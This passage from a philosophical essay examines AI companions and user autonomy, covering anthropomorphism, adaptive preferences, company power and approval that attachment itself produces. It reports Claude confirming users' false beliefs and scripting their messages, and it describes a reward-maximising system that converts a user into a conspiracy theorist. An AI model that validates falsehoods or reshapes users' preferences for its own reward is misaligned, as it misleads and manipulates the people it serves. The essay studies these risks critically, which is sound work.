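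Ana doesn't make this mistake. But Marchegiani's 2025 article, *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs*, links the threat to autonomy with anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. A user can know that a companion is software and still believe that it likes them or would suffer if they left. A false belief of this kind could undermine their autonomy if it guides their choices, just as being wrong about whether they were talking to a human would.

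One reply is that many users know what they are talking to and are playing along. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss philosophers who find such games much less worrying than critics do. When Ana's companion writes that it missed her, she can enjoy the message like a line in a play, without believing it.

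This is a good reply for someone who keeps the game separate from her decisions. But *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) points out that people routinely apply social norms to computers even when they know nobody is there. *Emotional Reliance on AI* (Cheong, Chen and colleagues) describes research in which some Replika users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's needs. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts probably by teenagers, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. Adults may not react the same way, but the diaries of Monti and colleagues suggest that this knowledge doesn't fully protect them either.

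Feelings of this kind don't by themselves show that someone has a false belief, since we feel sorry for characters in novels without believing that they exist. Autonomy depends on whether the user acts in a way that would make sense only if the belief were true. Ana does what she intends if she stays up until two because the conversation is fun. But her choice fails the intention test if she stays up because she can't bear to leave the companion lonely, even if she would say the next morning that software can't be lonely.

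Marchegiani's two tests give different results in Chloe's case. If she only intends to enjoy the conversation, her choice passes the intention test, because she can do that without knowing about the secret testing. Her choice fails the materiality test, because a reasonable person deciding how much time to spend with a companion would probably want to know that the company had chosen its messages to stop people from leaving. It fails even if Chloe wouldn't mind when told, because the materiality test concerns what a reasonable person would want to know.

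### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for threats to autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

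A single conversation rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines these results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

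| What the conversation could distort | How often the potential was severe | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's theory that strangers are following them | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements, as when a user relies on Claude to say who is right | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
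| Actions, as when Claude scripts a user's messages to a partner | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The first row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on users' approval, because people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes to have acted on them, still rated the conversations highly. Most of them showed no regret. Their ratings are not evidence that their judgement was sound, since the false belief made the conversation seem helpful.

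The low ratings in the other two rows are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But some of the regretful users said of messages they had sent, "it wasn't me", which is close to what Christman means by alienation.

The study gives some reason to worry about attachment. Claude's users showed severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Conversations with stronger attachment were more likely to have the potential to disempower the user. Among conversations with that potential, those with stronger attachment were also more likely to show signs that the user had actually been disempowered. But the researchers say attachment is not itself disempowering. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell whether attachment made people defer to Claude or whether people in trouble were more likely both to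 become attached and to defer.

Anthropic emphasises that users were "voluntarily ceding" their agency rather than being passive victims, since they asked Claude what to do and Claude obliged. Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation, but it fits the examples, in which users repeatedly asked for scripts and verdicts. Deferring to someone is also not always a loss of autonomy, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which another person takes the lead. The interpretation would be less convincing for Chloe, who never asked for messages that would keep her from logging off.

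### Other people and available options

Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a person who values close friendships can be fully empowered even if circumstances make such friendships impossible. Dev could therefore be fully empowered if he sees his situation clearly and acts on his values. Some philosophers think this leaves out too much. In *Relational Autonomy* (2000), Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected accounts on which relationships with other people can support autonomy, undermine it, or even partly constitute it.

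Marina Oshana holds one of the more demanding views. A man who chooses to become a slave after careful thought, and is content with his life, might meet both Frankfurt's and Christman's conditions for autonomy. Oshana denies that he is autonomous, because somebody else now has the final say over how he lives. She argues that an autonomous person needs real control over their life, a reasonable range of options and some security against other people's power.

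Stoljar argues that a preference is not autonomous if its content rests on an oppressive norm, even if the person has reflected on it. This could apply to the user whose companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. If she reassured him because she had absorbed the idea that a woman is responsible for a man's moods, Stoljar could doubt that the preference was her own. For Frankfurt, that would depend only on whether she wanted to be moved by it.

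Mackenzie's later work separates autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination requires freedom and opportunities, self-governance requires the ability to make choices that express one's own values, and self-authorisation requires regarding oneself as entitled to make those choices. A person can have more of one than another. Dev may govern himself very well while having few opportunities, which is a problem that his companion didn't cause. (Whether his lack of options has also shaped what he wants is a separate question.)

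Self-authorisation depends partly on how other people treat us, which complicates the case against companions. Leuenberger notes in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people who form close bonds with companions often face shame and stigma. If Ana's friends laugh at her whenever she mentions her companion, she may come to doubt her own judgement about how to live. Her friends would then be to blame for the loss of autonomy that followed from her attachment.

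Relational theorists also deny that a person becomes more autonomous simply by needing others less. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou describe the self as forming through relationships and requiring other people's emotional support. Someone who can leave a bad marriage because a friend lets her sleep on the sofa has gained control of her life by depending on the friend. We also often find out what we think by talking to somebody.

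A companion might provide some of this support. Leuenberger compares conversations with a companion to keeping a diary, because they centre on the user's life and can expose inconsistencies or self-deception. Users can also try out parts of themselves that they would be embarrassed to show other people. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that most of the ethical discussion concerned risks, but some researchers argued that human-like chatbots can support autonomy, for example by helping people form an identity or recover from trauma.

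A companion's help here is limited because, as Leuenberger points out, it has only the information the user chooses to share, and it tends to agree. An old friend could tell Ben that he used to return calls and has stopped. His companion could respond to this change only if Ben mentioned it, and might then assure him that he was right to protect his peace. Dependence on a companion is more likely to support his autonomy if it helps him see his situation clearly and gives him the confidence to change it.

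### Depending on a company

Depending on a companion also means depending on the company that runs it. Leuenberger points out that the user's friend or partner belongs to a third party, which can change it, restrict it or shut it down at any time. In 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay. The newsletter writer Coffey recounts that Luka restored it for existing users after a public outcry. Leuenberger adds that some users described changes to their companions' personalities as heartbreaking.

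Something similar happened with a general-purpose assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users complained. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model and tried to make the new one friendlier. Cheong and colleagues quote one user who wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight". OpenAI hadn't sold GPT-4o as a friend, but this user's loss was the same as if it had.

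A company can also use its power to raise prices. Suppose Ana pays £10 a month. In her first week she would have cancelled if the price had gone above £15, but now she would pay up to £60 rather than lose her companion. Her attachment lets the company charge her up to £45 a month more than it could have in her first week, even if it never does.

Ana may be less autonomous even while the company leaves the price and the companion alone. Exposure to a loss doesn't by itself set back her interest in stability, but some philosophers think exposure to another's power does make a person less free. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he lives as he wishes only with the master's permission. Ana similarly keeps her companion only as long as the company allows it.

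One objection is that this would make almost everyone unfree, since employers can dismiss us and a husband can leave. Pettit can answer that such power is less threatening when something checks it. Employment law restricts dismissals, and a husband usually has a lot to lose by leaving. Leuenberger similarly contrasts healthy human relationships, in which both people have invested, with companion relationships, in which neither the companion nor its provider returns the user's attachment.

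Competition would normally check the company, but it works less well once Ana is attached, because she can't take her companion with her to another app. Public complaint worked to some extent for users of Replika and GPT-4o because many of them noticed the same change at once. It wouldn't help Chloe, whose company can test a different message on her without anyone noticing.

A company's power can also shape a user's choices without the company using it. Ana might accept a new privacy policy, or keep paying during a month when she is short of money, because she is afraid of losing the companion. If she has never done anything like this, she has lost much less, though Pettit and Oshana would still object to her position.

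They are right that the company has too much power over something she cares about, but her approval of the bond may still be her own. She can sincerely endorse her attachment and dislike the terms the company sets, as a tenant can love a house and distrust the landlord. We can use Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts to judge whether the endorsement is her own, and Oshana's and Pettit's to judge the terms.

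A company could improve those terms without making Ana less attached. Namvarpour and colleagues cite recent proposals that providers give users notice before shutting down a companion, support them through the change and let them keep their conversation histories. An exported history wouldn't recreate the companion if the company had retired the model behind it. But with six months' notice, Ana would at least have time to say goodbye or look for another provider.

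## Adaptive preferences: valuing a companion for want of alternatives

Dev says he prefers his AI companion to people, but he is housebound and sees hardly anyone. This may be an adaptive preference, one that a person forms or keeps because better options are or seem out of reach. If so, his approval of the companion could be a poor guide to whether it is good for him, even if he is well informed and has thought about it carefully.

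### The fox and the grapes

The modern debate began with Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian has to say that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he no longer wants. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping them from him. A local council could make the same mistake about Dev by closing its visiting scheme because housebound residents with AI companions had stopped asking for visitors.

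Elster distinguished the fox's change in desires from character planning, in which people deliberately shape what they want. A Stoic or a Buddhist, for example, may train himself to want only what he can have. The fox's desires change without his choosing or noticing it. Elster thought the results usually differ too, because the fox thinks less of what he can't have, while someone who plans their character tends to think more of what they can have.

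Dev could have done either. After his second winter indoors, he may have decided to make the most of the company he had and started long conversations about cricket with his companion, while still thinking that a friend in the armchair would be better. Or, like the fox, he may have come to find people tiresome without ever deciding to.

We also need to know what Dev is comparing the companion with. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) describes a teenager whose first choice is to compose great music, followed by philosophy and then law. She chooses philosophy when she realises she isn't talented enough to be a great composer. Her ranking hasn't changed, so her preference for philosophy over law isn't adaptive in any interesting sense. It would be adaptive if she convinced herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. What it takes to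 get something also matters. A fox who learns that reaching the grapes would exhaust him can sensibly leave them alone and still believe they are sweet.

Dev could therefore mean several things when he says he prefers his companion:

- He would rather talk to it than to nobody. This is like choosing philosophy over law.
- He would rather talk to it than have the few visits he could get, because each one tires him for two days. This takes account of a real cost.
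- He would rather talk to it than see good friends, even if they could visit easily. This is adaptive if he came to think so because they can't.

We can't tell from Dev's contentment which he means. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, whose waste passes into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. They are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary colostomies, but they would still prefer to live without one. Dev might likewise be content with his evenings and still be delighted if a friend turned up.

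### Four accounts of what goes wrong

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes an adaptive preference suspect, and their accounts give different results for Ben and Dev.

| Account | A preference is suspect if | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | it formed behind the person's back, in response to what they couldn't have | Doubtful, since he could phone his friends | Yes, if he has come to think less of people without deciding to |
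| Martha Nussbaum | the person lacks something everyone is entitled to and has stopped minding | No, as long as he is still able to have friends | Yes |
| Serene Khader | it conflicts with basic flourishing and would probably change in better conditions | Possibly | Only if it leads him to turn company away |
| David Enoch | injustice towards the person shaped it | Only if somebody wronged him | It depends on why he is housebound |

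Elster suggested a way to rule out adaptive preferences. If we are free to do something and also free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped our wish to do it. Ben is free to phone his old friends, so he doesn't seem to prefer the companion for want of alternatives. But after years of not returning their calls, he may assume that they have given up on him. If he is simply mistaken, he could find out with one phone call. He is more like the fox if he believes it because doing so hurts less than admitting he could have called.

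Enoch argues that the fox is irrational because it responds to a reason of the wrong kind. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, if wanting human company makes Dev miserable, he has a reason to stop wanting it, but his misery doesn't make people worse company. Enoch adds that adapting can still be a very good idea, and that a preference that is irrational in this way is no less the person's own.

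In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum's test is what people are able to do and be. Her list of central capabilities includes affiliation, the ability to live with other people and show concern for them. Women who accept abuse as their lot are still entitled to be free of it. But people may choose not to use a capability, as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. On this account, Dev lacks something important however happy he is, while Ben lacks nothing on the list if he could still have friends and would rather not.

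*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (Khader, 2011) is about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions hostile to it, and that the person would probably give up in better conditions. Dev's preference for a companion over silence doesn't conflict with his flourishing, although a settled wish to send visitors away might. Ben's preference does conflict with his flourishing if friendship is part of it. But Khader wrote about deprivation and oppression, and it is unclear whether grief is the same kind of condition. We also don't know whether Ben would change his mind if someone persuaded him to go out to dinner a few times.

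Enoch's own proposal starts with the example of a woman whose community expects wives to go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She wholeheartedly agrees. Like the contented slave in Oshana's example, she has no inner conflict, but Enoch doubts that her preference is fully her own, because a social order that violates her rights has shaped it. On his view, a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice is and the more it shaped the preference.

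The reason Dev is housebound therefore matters. If an incurable illness keeps him indoors, perhaps nobody has wronged him, and his preference may be fully autonomous. If he is indoors because his landlord has refused for four years to fix the lift, the same preference may be much less autonomous.

Some preferences that result from injustice are not suspect. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with little except a piano. If the prisoner came to love playing it and still did after release, that love would still be the prisoner's own. Dev's fondness for his companion could be similar, a taste he acquired because he was stuck indoors with it. But if he has lost interest in people because they left him there, that loss seems more like the hungry woman's preference. Enoch admits to having no precise way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

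People can also absorb unjust ideas. *Consent and the formation of preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery after growing up in a society that teaches that only productive lives are valuable. Dev may also have absorbed the idea that a considerate disabled person doesn't ask for visits. Enoch could then doubt that Dev's preference was fully autonomous, even if nobody was to blame for Dev's illness.

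### Taking Dev at his word

Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences by pointing out how ordinary they are. Most of us like the food we grew up with and choose our careers from those open to us, and we don't usually think these preferences are worthless. Bruckner would presume that an adaptive preference is rational unless the person rejects it on reflection. Dev's preference would count as rational if he thought about how he came to have it and still stood by it.

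The hungry woman is an obvious counterexample, since she might stand by her preference too. But her preference leads her to give up food she could have eaten. Dev isn't giving up anyone's company when he talks to his companion, so there is much less reason to think he is mistaken about his own good.

Disabled people have particular reason to object when others explain away what they say. Many report that they are happy as they are, and others reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues that this reply isn't good enough on its own, because it assumes that disability is bad for them. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. A contented gay man's friends could have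 told him he was making the best of a bad situation, and they would not have accepted anything he said as evidence against that.

Dev's critics can easily argue in a circle, by saying that his preference must be adaptive because nobody would really choose a chatbot over people, and then dismissing Dev as a counterexample because his preference is adaptive. They have better grounds for thinking that isolation is bad for people in general, since lonely people often say so. But that supports only a presumption that it is bad for Dev, who knows better than his critics how hard a visit is for him.

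In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that being adaptive does not explain why a preference should be discounted. When we are right to discount one, it is because of some other fault. Ben's preference might rest on his false belief that his friends have given up on him, or conflict with things he cares about more. If we find no such fault, the fact that he adapted gives us no reason to discount it. Enoch would reply that a history of injustice matters in itself. Dorsey's argument is stronger when the question is what would be good for Ben, although a lack of options is still a warning that someone may not know what they are missing.

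Khader and Rosa Terlazzo both think some adaptive preferences are worrying, but they warn against treating the people who have them as dupes. Khader argues that what outsiders take for internalised oppression is often a sensible compromise made in bad circumstances, and that even people who have internalised oppression should have a say in how others try to help them. Terlazzo locates the problem in the options people had when they formed their preferences, so we need not blame them or doubt their competence. Terlazzo also does not think that calling a preference nonautonomous is enough to justify coercion.

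A neighbour who took this advice could offer to visit Dev on Tuesdays and say nothing about the companion. She wouldn't tell him that he doesn't know what he wants. Elster thought that preferences adapted to a lack of options tend to change back when the options return, whereas those we acquire by learning about the alternatives tend to last. If Dev is looking forward to Tuesdays by Christmas, his earlier preference for the companion was probably adaptive. If he still prefers the companion, that is harder to interpret, because he may like it better or he may be out of practice with people.

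### Companies that profit from loneliness

Dev had little company before he got his companion. Ben had friends, but his companion may have contributed to his losing them. The same product can therefore relieve one person's shortage of company and worsen another's. Muldoon and Parke argue that the firms selling these products have a financial reason to worsen the shortage.

Muldoon and Parke's term "cruel companionship" comes from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" for attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. A lonely user wants to stop being lonely, while the company wants the user to keep coming back. The company loses a customer when someone no longer needs the app and gets more revenue and data when someone becomes more dependent on it, so it can profit by prolonging the problem it says it will solve. Muldoon and Parke also object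 to advertisements by Replika's maker aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

Making money from a need isn't wrong in itself, since bakers make money from hunger. The worry is that companies have an incentive to hold back when a successful product would permanently end the need they profit from. Dating apps have this incentive too, because they may lose two customers whenever a couple stays together, yet some still introduce people who get married. The incentive is a reason to watch what companion companies do, but showing that they deepen loneliness would require evidence about their designs and what happens to users.

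Muldoon and Parke concede that companies' interests partly align with those of users who value the service, and that the dynamics they describe don't affect everyone. They also exclude general-purpose assistants because the companies behind them have different incentives, so their argument doesn't automatically apply to someone who confides in ChatGPT.

The strength of the incentive depends on how the company charges. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 for each hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. If Ben talks to his companion for three hours every evening, he brings in about $33 a year:

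3 × 365 × $0.03 ≈ $33

With advertising, the figure would be about $164. If Ben pays a fixed monthly fee, the company loses nothing when he spends an evening with friends, as long as he renews, but if advertisers pay for his attention, it loses about 45 cents every time he goes out. Both arrangements give the company a reason to keep Ben attached, but advertising also gives it a reason to compete with his friends for each evening.

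Suppose the company did compete with Ben's friends, by designing the app to keep users at home, and Ben then lost interest in them. Enoch describes a similar case in his version of the fable, where the fox was entitled to the grapes and Aesop took them away because he needed a story. Enoch holds that the fox's later indifference would not be autonomous. Nobody is entitled to have friends, but Ben is arguably entitled to keep the ones he has without a company working against him. The company could hardly defend itself by saying that he no longer misses them.

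The company may profit from Dev's loneliness without doing anything to prolong it, but it could still exploit him. If it worked out from his messages that he had nobody else to talk to, and charged him twice what it charges Ana, it would be taking unfair advantage of his situation. He might still be better off paying than being alone. Because people can benefit from deals that exploit them, showing that the company exploits Dev doesn't establish that it harms him.

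### From adaptive to harmful

Even if Dev's preference is adaptive, it doesn't follow that giving him what he prefers harms him. A critic might argue that it does, because an adaptive preference isn't a reliable guide to what is good for him. But an unreliable guide isn't evidence either way, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees isn't evidence of whether the room is warm or cold.

The first step is also too strong, because adaptation may distort only part of Dev's ranking. Suppose, with invented scores, that an evening with friends would be worth 80 points to him, an evening with the companion 50 and an evening of silence 20. He ranked them in that order before he adapted, but now he puts the companion ahead of friends. He is wrong about that, but still right that the companion is better than silence. Since his friends can't come, only the comparison with silence affects his evening,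 and he gains 30 points by acting on it.

A person with an adaptive preference undervalues something they can't have. But whether a choice harms them depends on what they would have had otherwise. If that isn't the thing they undervalue, satisfying the preference can be entirely good for them.

Adaptation becomes a disadvantage when the options improve. Suppose the landlord mends the lift and Dev's friends invite him over, but he stays at home because he now finds people tiresome. He loses 30 each time, the difference between 80 and 50. The companion is responsible for that loss only if it helped to form this attitude, for example by agreeing whenever he complained about people. Ben may already be in this position, because he could simply phone his friends.

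People can also change so much that the thing they adapted to becomes best for them. Terlazzo argues that this is possible on the most widely defended theories of well-being, but that the person might have been better off changing in some other way. After five years, dinner with friends might be such a strain for Ben that he is better off at home with his companion. It could still have been better for him to become someone who enjoyed those dinners when his wife died. Coming to prefer the companion would then have harmed him, even if spending tonight with it does not.

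A preference can also mislead us about what other people owe someone. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates "well-being" adaptive preferences, which are unreliable guides to a person's interests, from "justice" adaptive preferences, which are unreliable guides to just policy. Begon considers only the former irrational. Even if Dev is completely right that his companion is the best thing in his week, the landlord still owes him a working lift. The council that closes its visiting scheme because residents seem content is mistaken about justice, even if they are right about their own interests.

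### Who harms Dev

Dev's preference may therefore be a sign that he has gone without something important, but the companion need not be what deprived him of it. If an unpreventable illness keeps him indoors, and people have done what they reasonably can for him, he may be badly off without anyone having harmed him. If a landlord's neglect or the loss of a bus service keeps him there, he has more reason to complain about the landlord or the council than about the company.

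Muldoon and Parke's wider argument supports looking beyond the company. They argue that declining public investment in mental health services, community facilities and welfare has left a "care vacuum" that companies are eager to fill. They worry that selling companions turns loneliness into a private problem that each person must manage by buying something. This may be true of companions in general, but Dev's subscription didn't cause the day centre to close.

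Dev also didn't agree to its closure by subscribing. Enoch points out that someone who picks the best of several bad options consents to that option over the others, but not to having only those options. Still, deleting his companion without improving his other options would, in Enoch's phrase, add "insult to injury".

The company is sometimes partly to blame. Suppose Dev's niece used to call on Sundays and now calls less because he no longer seems alone, or the council drops him from its visiting list for the same reason. His companion would then be reducing his access to human contact without changing what he wants. The studies of users' loneliness and social lives would struggle to detect this, because they rely mostly on users' reports about themselves and don't cover relatives' reasons for no longer calling. The niece and the council would be responsible for their own decisions, but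 the company would share the responsibility if it had sold the app to families and councils as a replacement for visits.

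## Endorsement that the attachment itself produces

Having company can change what people want, and so can lacking it. Suppose a month after the funeral, Ben's sister mentioned a man who spent every evening talking to a chatbot, and Ben said he would hate to end up like that. A few weeks later he downloaded an app out of curiosity. Now he talks to it every evening and is glad he does. His opinion changed because he became attached to the chatbot, not because anyone argued him out of it.

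If the attachment produced Ben's approval, he might well approve of the attachment whether or not it was good for him. We could instead consider what Ben thought before the attachment, but he had never tried a companion then. We could also imagine an ideal Ben who knows all the facts and makes no errors in reasoning. But his judgment would still depend on his values, and we would have to decide whether to give him Ben's old values or his new ones.

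### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem in their work on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice, such as automatic pension enrolment, that steer people without removing any options. In *Nudge* (2008), they wrote that the aim should be to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the choice of destination to them. Judging a nudge by whether people think it makes them better off works well when they know what they want. The woman who told Chen and Hiniker that she was trying to use her companion less would probably approve of a reminder to log off, both before and after receiving it.

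The standard is less helpful when a nudge creates the preference by which people judge it. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover and prefers it. If she had started with an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that one. The standard rules out any plan she would dislike, but it gives no basis for choosing between these two. Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare in such cases, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. He is also somewhat uneasy about counting altered preferences as success, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

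*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the standard gives no single answer about life-changing experiences, because people may be happy with whichever choice they make. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches us something we could learn only by having it and also changes our core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Ben is happy with his companion, but if he had gone back to his friends, he might have been happy with them and still appalled by the man with the chatbot. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might settle such cases. For Ben, that would return us to the theories of well-being, whose disagreements were a large part of the reason for relying on his own judgement.

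Ben's change was also gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry describes love as transforming people little by little: coffee with someone doesn't change your life, nor does the dinner that follows, but decades later you are a different person. Ben opened an app on several hundred evenings without ever deciding to become someone who prefers an AI companion to his friends. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big changes in steps we can reverse, such as living together before marrying. Each month of growing dependence makes the app harder for Ben to delete, so using it fits this advice less well than it seems to.

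### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by predicting that they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is a good way to decide. If you will be glad tomorrow that you worked tonight instead of going to the cinema, that is a good reason to think you should work. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby might know that she would love the child and be glad to have had it, and Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older.

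The girl's later gladness would be reasonable, because she would love that particular child. But she doesn't love the child yet, so she can't use that love to justify having the child. Harman concludes that a preference we will reasonably hold in the future may not be reasonable to hold now.

Being glad about a choice is usually evidence that it was good, because we are usually glad as a result of its being good. Harman lists several things that can break this connection, including love or attachment, and being unable to identify with the person we would otherwise have become. Both could apply to Ben, who is attached to his companion and may hardly recognise himself in a man who spends his weekends with friends. His gladness is therefore poor evidence that downloading the app was good for him, though it isn't evidence that the app was bad for him either.

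The strength of Ben's gladness doesn't show that the attachment has left him better off. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would love it, and she would be more intensely glad to have had it than she would ever have been about deciding not to. Ben may similarly feel more strongly about his companion than he would have felt about keeping up with old friends.

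One might object that Ben's case is worse than the mother's. She can care about her child for its own sake, but Lott and Hasselberger deny that anyone can care about an AI companion that way. If they are right, it may not be reasonable for Ben to prefer his present life for the companion's sake. But he could prefer it for his own. Harman thinks deaf adults can reasonably be glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies, because deafness has shaped who they are. (Harman also thinks parents should generally choose the cure, which many deaf people dispute.) Ben might likewise value the person he has become.

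### Weighing Ben's earlier and later selves

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) shows that asking people both before and after a nudge isn't enough to repair Thaler and Sunstein's standard. Imagine someone who values a future as a parent at 128 and a future without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value these futures at only 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, but they would surely do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

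Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The score for a possible life is a weighted average of how much each self within that life values it. We must normally give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, but we may give our present self more. If the prospective parent gives three-quarters of the weight to their present self, parenthood scores

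(3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99

which is less than the 120 for remaining childless. A nudge is legitimate only if the person's weighted scores favour it both beforehand and afterwards.

These invented numbers measure how much Ben values each life, which may differ from how well that life goes for him.

| Who is judging | Life with the companion | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben before he downloads the app | 20 | 60 |
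| Ben later, if he has the companion | 80 | 30 |
| Ben later, if he never had it | 20 | 60 |

Life without the companion scores 60 whatever the weights, because Ben would value it at 60 throughout. If he gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever self is making the judgement, life with the companion scores:

- **Before:** (3/4 × 20) + (1/4 × 80) = 35
- **Now:** (1/4 × 20) + (3/4 × 80) = 65

Ben approves now but would not have approved before, so nudging him towards the app would fail Pettigrew's test.

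The calculation leaves out the 30 in the table because only the selves who live a life contribute to that life's score. This is a useful safeguard, because a companion would not improve its own score by persuading Ben that his friends were tiresome.

However, a nudge that fails the test could pass if it produced a stronger attachment. If Ben came to value life with the companion at 200 instead of 80, that life would score 65 beforehand, and the nudge would pass. Pettigrew accepts a similar result for a reluctant parent who will come to love a child enormously. The result is harder to accept when a company could pass the test by making its customers more attached.

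Pettigrew's partial answer is that Ben gets to set the weights. Ben could give very little weight to a future self he doesn't recognise. If he hasn't set any weights, whoever nudges him needs strong evidence of how he would set them. Pettigrew also objects to governments, and perhaps other actors with great power over people's lives, giving people ends they would not have set for themselves. That objection could apply to a company that Ben depends on.

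According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the method treats our future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes we can compare how strongly different selves value things. If the companion has only made Ben more effusive, so that 80 now means what 40 used to mean, his present score for life with it falls from 65 to 35, and even he no longer approves by Pettigrew's method.

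Designers of AI systems must also choose whether to judge a change by the person's preferences before or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 because Bob hates the idea, but each later step scores +100 because by then he likes it. A system that maximises the total score will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps. Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this problem, but this approach can lock a person's initial preferences in. A therapy chatbot that used it might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought because the patient endorsed them at the start.

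Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each either allowed some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome change. If the system had taught Bob to love opera, for example, we might be grateful for its persistence. We therefore need to know what changed and how, as well as who approved of the change and when.

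### Parents, converts and spouses

Parenthood, religious conversion and marriage also lead people to approve of them. If we dismissed Ben's approval just because his attachment produced it, we would have to dismiss the approval of most devoted parents too. We need to find a relevant difference between these cases or treat them alike.

One possible difference is that people who plan to have a child usually know they will come to love it and want different things, so they can decide whether they want that to happen. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress the importance of such "preference-change preferences". The philosopher Agnes Callard likewise describes people who aspire to values they only partly understand, such as someone who takes up wine tasting to learn what there is to appreciate. If Ana read about companions and then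 decided to let herself become attached to one, her approval now would fulfil an earlier plan, whereas Ben had no such plan. But people also fall in love without planning to, so a lack of foresight alone can't discredit approval.

Another possible difference is freedom to leave. Parents have very little of it, but we don't usually think this makes their love suspect. They have a duty to stay because a child needs them, whereas nobody needs Ben to keep his app. Freedom to leave still matters as evidence, since a convert's staying is stronger evidence if she could leave without losing her family than if she would lose everyone she knows.

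The clearest difference is that a company may have designed the change for profit, though universities also charge fees and hope to transform their students. It matters more whether the designer has a reason to stop if the change is bad for the person. A university whose graduates regretted going there would eventually struggle to recruit, but a company that earns more the longer people talk can profit from a user's attachment even if the user would have been happier without it. Chloe's company also hid what it was doing, which raises the separate problem of manipulation.

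These differences help us decide how much respect a person's approval deserves, but they don't make it good evidence that the person is better off. On Harman's view, even a mother who chose freely and knew what to expect may be glad she had her child because she loves it, not because having it was best for her. We can respect her approval, and Ana's, without treating either as proof that the person is better off.

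### Testing an endorsement

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that Ben's companion is good for him. If attached users say they approve 90% of the time when a companion is good for them and 80% of the time when it isn't, his approval barely changes the odds:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

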